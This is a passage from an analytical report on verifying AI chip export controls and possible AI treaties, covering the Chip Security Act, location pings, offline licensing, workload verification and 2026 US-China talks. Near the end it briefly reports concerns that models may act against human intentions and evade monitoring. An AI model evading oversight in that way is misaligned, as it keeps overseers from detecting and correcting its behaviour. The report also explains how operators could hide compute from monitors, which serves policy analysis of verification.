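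Supporters have slightly overstated what this clause does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The clause says only that Congress is not ordering such functions, which is weaker than a prohibition. The June text adds that the bill does not limit the department's other enforcement powers. If existing law lets BIS require a shutdown function as a condition of an export licence, the bill would not change that.

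Excluding new hardware also weakens enforcement. Firmware can be deployed quickly, but the stronger protections against key theft that CNAS and Petrie wanted would require new chips. The June version lets the department support research on such protections, but not use the bill to require them for location checks.

### The industry's case and the replies to it

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill again in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

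The Action Fund replied that the trade groups had set an impossible condition, because they wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale but opposed the deployment that could provide that proof. The Fund pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. In one demonstration, the landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, which Transformer took as a sign that a tracking network might not need many servers of its own.

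The prototypes are good evidence that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but much weaker evidence that a system could track hundreds of thousands of chips across dozens of countries while opponents tried to deceive it. The association therefore had good reason to say "untested" but little reason to say "infeasible". The industry's objection to the timetable also had some merit when applied to the first version. Transformer reported that some critics called 180 days unrealistic because major chip design changes typically take two to three years. A firmware update takes far less time, but Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, which would still have used up all 180 days. The June 2026 text gives the trade groups something close to the review they had asked for, though with a deadline at the end.

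In its replies on privacy, the Action Fund correctly says that a ping reveals much less than the power and temperature data chip operators already collect. Its claim that a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles is true only if a landmark server is close and the connection is fast, because the reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond. It also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. This matches the reporting duty in the 2025 drafts, but every version also lets the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep a record of them.

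Trade groups had also argued that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The sponsors respond in the bill's opening statements that better detection of smuggling will allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. The Action Fund similarly argues that without tracking, the government must either restrict whole regions or accept smuggling. This is plausible, but under the bill, the department would only recommend ways of relaxing the controls. Foreign buyers would get the tracking first, with no guarantee that the controls would be relaxed later.

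The requirement would create customers for firms that sell audits, tracking software or landmark servers. The June text enlarged that market by letting any organization the department considers reliable attest to a chip's location. (Attestation here means a legal statement by a company, not a cryptographic one by a chip.) These firms have a commercial reason to say tracking is easy, while chip companies have a commercial reason to say it is hard.

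### What Nvidia said in public and in private

Nvidia declined to endorse the bill in 2025. It said publicly that its chips had no kill switches, back doors or spyware and should not have any. Transformer points out that pings need none of these. But Nvidia's problem was as much commercial as technical, because a foreign customer who distrusts American chips may not care whether the tracking function could also switch them off.

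On November 12, 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original cosponsors, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarized the interview. Foster said Nvidia had never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

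The account comes from one supporter of the bill, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. It is still credible, because the Action Fund had already quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considered the private acknowledgment more than Nvidia had ever said in public. The acknowledgment may differ from Nvidia's earlier statement only in degree. The earlier statement was about whether Nvidia could develop such software, while Foster was describing the measures in the bill. Some of those measures, such as audits, are plainly feasible, so "we can do this" does not necessarily mean that Nvidia thought pings would stop a determined smuggler.

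Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so Foster's account gives some reason to doubt the association's warning about feasibility, but it doesn't weaken the arguments about cost and foreign trust.

### Beijing's questions

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in the summer of 2025, worried that the chips could be shut down remotely. That worry had some basis in the bill. The May text required the Commerce Department to examine ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function, which a reader in Beijing could reasonably take to include switching them off. Huizenga wrote his clause on kill switches before the summons, so he did not add it in response.

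The clause could not have settled the matter, because China's government had its own reasons to steer companies toward domestic chips, and a promise by Congress not to order a function does not prove that the function is missing. A Chinese buyer would want to inspect the firmware, or have someone it trusted do so. The designers of a treaty verification system would have to meet that demand, but the Chip Security Act's sponsors did not have to, because the bill applies to American exports whether or not China approves.

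China's government objected more broadly in July 2026, when congressional leaders moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense act. It called the American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Tracking chips that China is allowed to buy

The case for tracking became harder to make once the Trump administration began allowing more chip sales to China. It let Nvidia resume H20 sales there in July 2025. A January 2026 rule then made it possible to sell the much more powerful H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, by having BIS consider licence applications case by case.

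Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had warned Transformer that location verification "only makes sense" if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop wanting to. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thought the White House was giving more weight to American companies' market share. If a Chinese company can buy a good chip legally, it has less reason to pay a smuggler, and every chip the government approves makes searching for smuggled ones look less worthwhile.

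Miller also gave the main reply, that selling older chips could reduce smuggling without ending it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned and were far better than anything China could make. Even the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia was rumored to be planning for China, would have about half the performance of the company's best model.

Lawful sales to China also make location checks less useful for detecting diversion. A chip that BIS has licensed for a commercial buyer in Shanghai might later be diverted to a military laboratory in the same city. Its location would hardly change, so landmark servers outside China could not detect the move, though an inspector or a check on the chip's workload might. Under the March and June 2026 texts, the test is whether a chip was "illegally diverted", which is a better test than location when some chips may lawfully be in China. But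 the main requirement covers only diversion to a destination of concern, not a second move after the chip has lawfully arrived there. The department's optional record of end users comes closer to addressing that second move.

Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Less advanced chips had still earned it $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

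### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits.

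Nvidia had thus accepted compulsory monitoring for part of its foreign market before Congress required it. The choice of customers makes sense because Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose equipment Nvidia could not fully account for, was in the same business. If Megaspeed had run the software honestly, an automatically updated inventory would have exposed a gap of 50,000 chips sooner than a visit by Nvidia's staff.

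That assumption is the weak point, because the operator can disable or remove the reporting program, as Rajaraman and colleagues warned when Nvidia's fleet-management service was still optional. Making the software compulsory gives Nvidia a reason to ask questions, and perhaps to refuse further sales, when reports stop, but it does not make the reports hard to falsify. Unless the chip signs its reports, inventory software depends much more on the owner's cooperation than a ping does.

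The requirement also doesn't cover buyers who don't present themselves as cloud companies, such as a shell company that orders servers and ships them straight to China. Even so, it could affect how the Chip Security Act is applied. Faisal describes the bill as requiring location tracking or "inventory monitoring", and Nvidia could offer Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply. The Commerce Department would then have to decide whether the seller's software was reliable enough when running on the buyer's computers.

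### Foster's plan for licences to operate chips

Foster also planned a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, putting the idea behind offline licensing into law. The Chip Security Act would help BIS detect missing chips, but they would keep working for whoever had them. Under Foster's plan, a smuggled chip would stop working without a valid licence, even if American officials could not reach its owner.

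The plan would require most of what the Chip Security Act's sponsors have promised to avoid. Making a chip need permission to run hinders its capability, and many foreign buyers would call this a kill switch. It would also contradict Nvidia's public assurances and confirm Beijing's suspicions about American hardware. The licence check would need stronger security than a location ping, because anyone who defeated it would have a fully working chip and, inside China, little else to fear. Owners who defeat a location check still have to worry about audits and missing records.

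Operating licences could do more than enforce export controls, because a regulator who controls how long chips run can also limit how much training their owners do. Petrie made that connection in 2024. The Chip Security Act gives the government no such control, which probably explains some of its support.

### Into the annual defense act

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so members often attach bills to it that might never get a vote of their own. Attaching a bill does not guarantee that it will pass, however. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the GAIN AI Act, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

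Three chip bills were in the 2026 negotiations. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies. The Chip Security Act would deal with chips after they leave the United States. The bills partly reinforce each other, because no newly exported Blackwell chip could be in China lawfully during the Blackwell ban, so finding one there would be strong evidence of diversion.

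On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, backed all three. She said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Her position is closer to the May 2025 text than to the June 2026 one, because the later version would accept an audit of an untagged chip.

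As of December 4, negotiators had not released the text of the defense act, and neither chamber had voted on it. The final wording could differ from Huizenga's June amendment, especially on whether companies must report chips they can't account for. If Congress adopts the amendment's timetable and the president signs the act in December, the Commerce Department's report will be due in July 2027 and its proposed rule in September. Exporters might not have to comply until December 2027, two and a half years after Cotton introduced a bill with a 180-day deadline.

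## Workload verification continues and talk of agreements returns (2024 to 2026)

In August 2025, Bill Huizenga dropped workload verification from the studies in his Chip Security Act. Researchers had just published some of the most detailed work on it so far, and many of them had also worked on export controls. ARIA, a British government research agency, had commissioned a three-part study of treaty hardware from a team that included James Petrie, who designed the offline licensing scheme, and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the first plan for ping-based location checks. Mauricio Baker had returned to workload verification with Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim, who had both worked on RAND's 2024 paper about exempting chips from export controls.

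### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues asked how states could check whether projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months follow agreed rules. A rule might cap the size of a training run, or require developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. To check either rule, inspectors first have to find out which models, data and code the chips ran.

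The owner of the chips first declares what work the chips did. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declaration is true, meaning that the models and their outputs came from the declared work and pass any required tests. They also have to confirm that it is complete, meaning that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centers and that there are no hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips.

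Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

The first layer is built into the chip, which keeps traces of its activity for inspectors to analyze confidentially. This layer is the closest to Shavit's 2023 scheme and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it requires a government to trust chips that a rival's companies designed. Inspectors might scan the circuits of a finished chip and compare them with an agreed design, though researchers still have to develop a way to do this.

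The second layer is network taps. Devices that both sides have examined would intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would look for traffic that doesn't fit the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing chips. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its owner claimed.

In the third layer, inspectors use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data center has done. They repeat samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster to check that it is genuine, then compare the declared total with the estimate. For example, at the rate used earlier for offline licensing, 10,000 chips can perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If the meter readings suggest that the chips were busy all month but the declared work adds up to 8 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth of the estimated computing is undeclared.

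The estimate depends on how efficiently the owner's software uses the chips. If inspectors could be wrong by 10%, an owner could hide about 10^24 operations a month, or 1.2 × 10^25 a year. Baker and colleagues therefore list better estimates of efficiency and power use among the main research problems.

The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need no new technology, and all have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but their findings are harder for third parties to check.

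If each of the six layers had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a violator would escape all of them about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a secret data center with a small, loyal staff could weaken several at once, because it would have no taps or meters and few people who could report it.

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of those answers are still theoretical.

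### A second processor to watch the first

The ARIA study developed a kind of treaty hardware called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the security system and what governments could do with it. The technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers both new chips and ways to retrofit old ones.

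*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the main design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and all the data that enters or leaves the chip. The processor can count operations without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data and sign the results. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

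A complete count of a chip's operations would also let its owner prove that the chip was not used for a secret training run. If the declared work accounts for every operation, the chip had no time left for one. A treaty on training could hardly work without this kind of proof, which a ping cannot provide.

Petrie and colleagues recommended open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders could examine them. They also proposed that the chips' operating licences require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. The aim was to stop any one country from controlling the chips, whereas Petrie's 2024 design for export controls had allowed for several regulators as a safeguard against stolen keys.

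According to Ansari, nobody has built one of these processors or tested it against physical attack, and the published research includes no estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought strong physical protection could take several years. They had also concluded that their original idea of having chips check compliance entirely automatically was unlikely to work, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

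### Which agreements states could check

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative instead began by asking which agreements governments might want. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made verification difficult by assuming that developers could spread training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

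Even so, they found that states could already verify some agreements. Governments could pool money or chips in a joint project, for instance, because a shared institution naturally gives its members information about what it does. Governments could also share knowledge about AI risks if they accepted that others might misuse it.

Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 states could not verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs simple verification devices in data centers, plus a data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests. They thought detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

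They also argued for doing this research before anyone has agreed to a treaty. Late in the Cold War, new ways to verify missiles widened the range of possible agreements and eventually allowed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The precedent supports early research, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over those missiles for years, whereas no government was negotiating a limit on AI training in 2025.

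### The three mechanisms compared

Ansari's April 2026 study covers both export controls and treaties. He sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He based the ratings on his own reading of published research and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| | Location verification | Offline licensing | Workload verification |
|---|---|---|---|
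| What must be proved | The chip is not in a forbidden country | The chip holds a valid licence | The declared work is true, and nothing is missing |
| To whom | BIS or the exporter | The chip itself, after a regulator has approved the licence | Rival governments |
| Against whom | Smugglers and front companies | An owner who has the chip and may attack it | A state with its own laboratories and intelligence services |
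| Hardware changes | None for a first version, but it needs landmark servers | None for a first version; tamper-resistant chips for hostile owners | New chips, or taps, sensors and secure enclosures around existing ones, plus a trusted cluster |
| How soon | About a year by IAPS's 2026 estimate; "near-term" for Ansari | Within a year for Petrie's firmware; years for a version that resists hostile owners | Inspections and rough power checks now; five years for Harack and colleagues; 6 to 8 years or more for Ansari |
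| Secrets exposed | Rough location, and ownership if there is a register | Whatever the regulator asks on the application, but nothing about the work | Potentially models, data and code, unless the analysis stays confidential |

### Is a treaty the hardest case?

Ansari concluded that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. These include counters that record a chip's operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and shutdown functions built into the hardware. His estimate of 6 to 8 years or more combines CNAS's 2024 estimates of the time needed to develop the mechanisms and the further four years needed for chips with them to become widespread. Harack and colleagues estimated a shorter time, partly because their scheme adds devices to data centers and does not depend on a new generation of chips.

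The delay matters because governments can only insist on new features while a few companies make all the best chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Work that began in 2026 and took six to eight years would finish between 2032 and 2034.

Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the computers shared their results only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. Training BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory look like 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 operations each. Location checks would work as well as before, but it would be much harder for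 inspectors to find every part of a run.

However, Ansari rates physical inspections and rough power monitoring, both treaty tools, as deployable now. A power meter can show that a large cluster is running, though it can't distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. Software that also uses data on network traffic and processor activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

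Ansari's categories also make treaties as a group look harder to verify than they need to. He puts a US–China agreement in the "bilateral" category with export-control enforcement and reserves the treaty category for agreements among many countries. Yet a cap on training would need much the same evidence with two parties as with fifty. The difficulty depends mainly on what the rule covers. Satellites, power meters and inspectors might be enough to verify a limit on data center size, but they could not show what data went into a model.

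Offline licensing is the other exception. Ansari thinks a treaty can tolerate some attacks on chips if they leave evidence, because inspectors can find it and the other government can respond. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state, and he worries more that a state might plant a flaw during design or manufacture that affects every chip. But a licence on a smuggled chip in China has to withstand attacks, because no American inspector will be there to find the evidence. Ansari rates licence-based shutdown as still needing research, the same rating he gives proofs of training.

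Petrie designed a sturdier version of licensing, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip can each stop part of it. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defenses against known attacks. So enforcing export controls with licenses could be nearly as hard as verifying the content of training, which is harder than checking locations.

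### Technical and political reasons for the preference

Location verification is technically easier to start with because a first version can run on existing chips, while workload verification needs devices that nobody has finished and that rival governments would have to trust.

Readiness is only part of the explanation. Training inspectors and setting up international whistleblower programs need no new hardware, but governments had little reason to start either because there was no agreement to verify. On the export side, Representative Foster planned a bill on operating licences even though the hardware to protect those licences from hostile owners did not exist.

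Politics also favored export controls, which the United States could enforce without China's consent. A treaty would limit American companies as well as Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries had backed away from stricter rules on large-scale AI because they feared falling behind the other country. Verification could reduce that fear by showing each side what the other was doing, but a government that fears falling behind is less likely to invest in verification.

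Baker and colleagues think this could change suddenly. They compare a possible AI disaster or near miss with the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control fairly quickly. The methods available after such a shock would depend on research governments had already funded.

### Would export-control tools help or harm a treaty?

Ansari is the clearest supporter of the idea that export-control tools could lead to a treaty. He proposes three stages, each building on the one before: domestic regulation, then enforcement between pairs of countries, including export controls and chip tracking, and finally a treaty among many countries. He compares this to nuclear arms control, which began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison has a weakness, because both governments accepted those agreements, whereas the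 United States imposed its chip controls on China.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that export controls and cooperation can go together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on slowing AI development, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarized this step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This claim is weaker than Ansari's, because controls could be compatible with a treaty without helping to build one.

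Chinese critics called this position contradictory. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the September essay had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, and that Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei admits the world needs China's cooperation while calling for restrictions on China.

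Global Times has an interest in this argument because it is a state newspaper and Beijing wants looser controls. Amodei has an interest too, since his company competes with Chinese developers. But his own words support part of the criticism. According to Global Times, he wrote that his measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. That gives Chinese officials good reason to wonder whether American safety proposals are also meant to keep China behind.

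The concern extends beyond China. Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organization that China launched with 29 countries in July 2026.

Treaty verification could reuse some of the technology developed for export-control enforcement. Research on tamper-resistant enclosures and key protection would transfer best, because both uses need hardware that resists or reveals an attack by its owner. Methods for signing messages and checking firmware would also transfer. Nvidia's own keys and firmware would not, because China would have little reason to trust them.

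A BIS register of exported chips would be a useful start on a treaty register, but it would lack Huawei's chips and those that American companies use at home. Auditors could apply their experience of counting chips and spotting fake servers, although treaty inspectors would need access that commercial auditors don't have. Landmark servers outside China would help less.

The most important missing part is a way to check what chips compute. Location checks work without it, and the later versions of the Chip Security Act do not require research on it. Export-control enforcement could therefore become very good at tracking chips without solving the central problem of a training treaty.

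The harm to trust is harder to measure. China's questioning of Nvidia shows that even discussing tracking can make American hardware suspect, and a mechanism that shuts chips down would probably do more damage than one that only reports a location. But Beijing objects mainly to being denied the chips, so its main complaint would remain if the United States dropped location checks and kept its export controls.

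Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how foreign buyers use American chips could replace some of the broad bans. China would then gain something from verification, and the United States could in effect use its export controls to bargain. According to Roytburg, loosening those controls was one of Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026.

### The talks of 2026

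Presidents Trump and Xi held their first AI guardrail talks of that year in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in September.

In the second round, held in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

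After the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the rivalry over technology as unresolved.

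Xinhua's list of outcomes contains no limit on training and no verification of computing. An incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own problems. It could still help in an emergency and would give officials some practice sharing sensitive information, but neither side has to let anyone check its reports.

Trump and Xi met for the third time on November 19, in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. On the same day, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

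The most specific result was an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would also be very difficult to check. Harack and colleagues put AI-enabled weapons among the hardest subjects to verify, and a record of what a chip computed would not show whether an officer had really considered the AI's advice. The Shenzhen talks have not produced any verification of computing either.

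The year's events are evidence against the claim that export controls make any cooperation impossible. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and Xi still agreed to guardrails. But the agreements required very little of either government. China's willingness to discuss incidents while under export controls is weak evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

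### Companies discuss limits on themselves

In September, Amodei had proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The governments adopted only something like the alert system.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts that text. A lower loss generally means a stronger model.

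Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

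Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, using almost no extra resources. Limiting only pretraining might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He recommended also tracking the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

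None of these measures verifies computing. Companies could use them to decide when to slow down, but not to check whether a rival had done so. An outsider could check a reported loss with little computation by running the model on a fixed set of text. But to detect whether the developer had manipulated that loss, the outsider would need to know how the model was trained, which would require workload verification.

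Other proposals from the same autumn do deal with computing, but only inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company divides its computing among different kinds of work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

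Dean and Larsen worked out a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A company would log every job its chips run, including the type of work, the model and the number of chip-hours. It would then publish the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable. In their example, slowing down cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and just over half of the company's computing then serves customers.

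Dean and Larsen admit that the basic logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to mislabel their work. They argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000. At the rate used earlier, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than two months.
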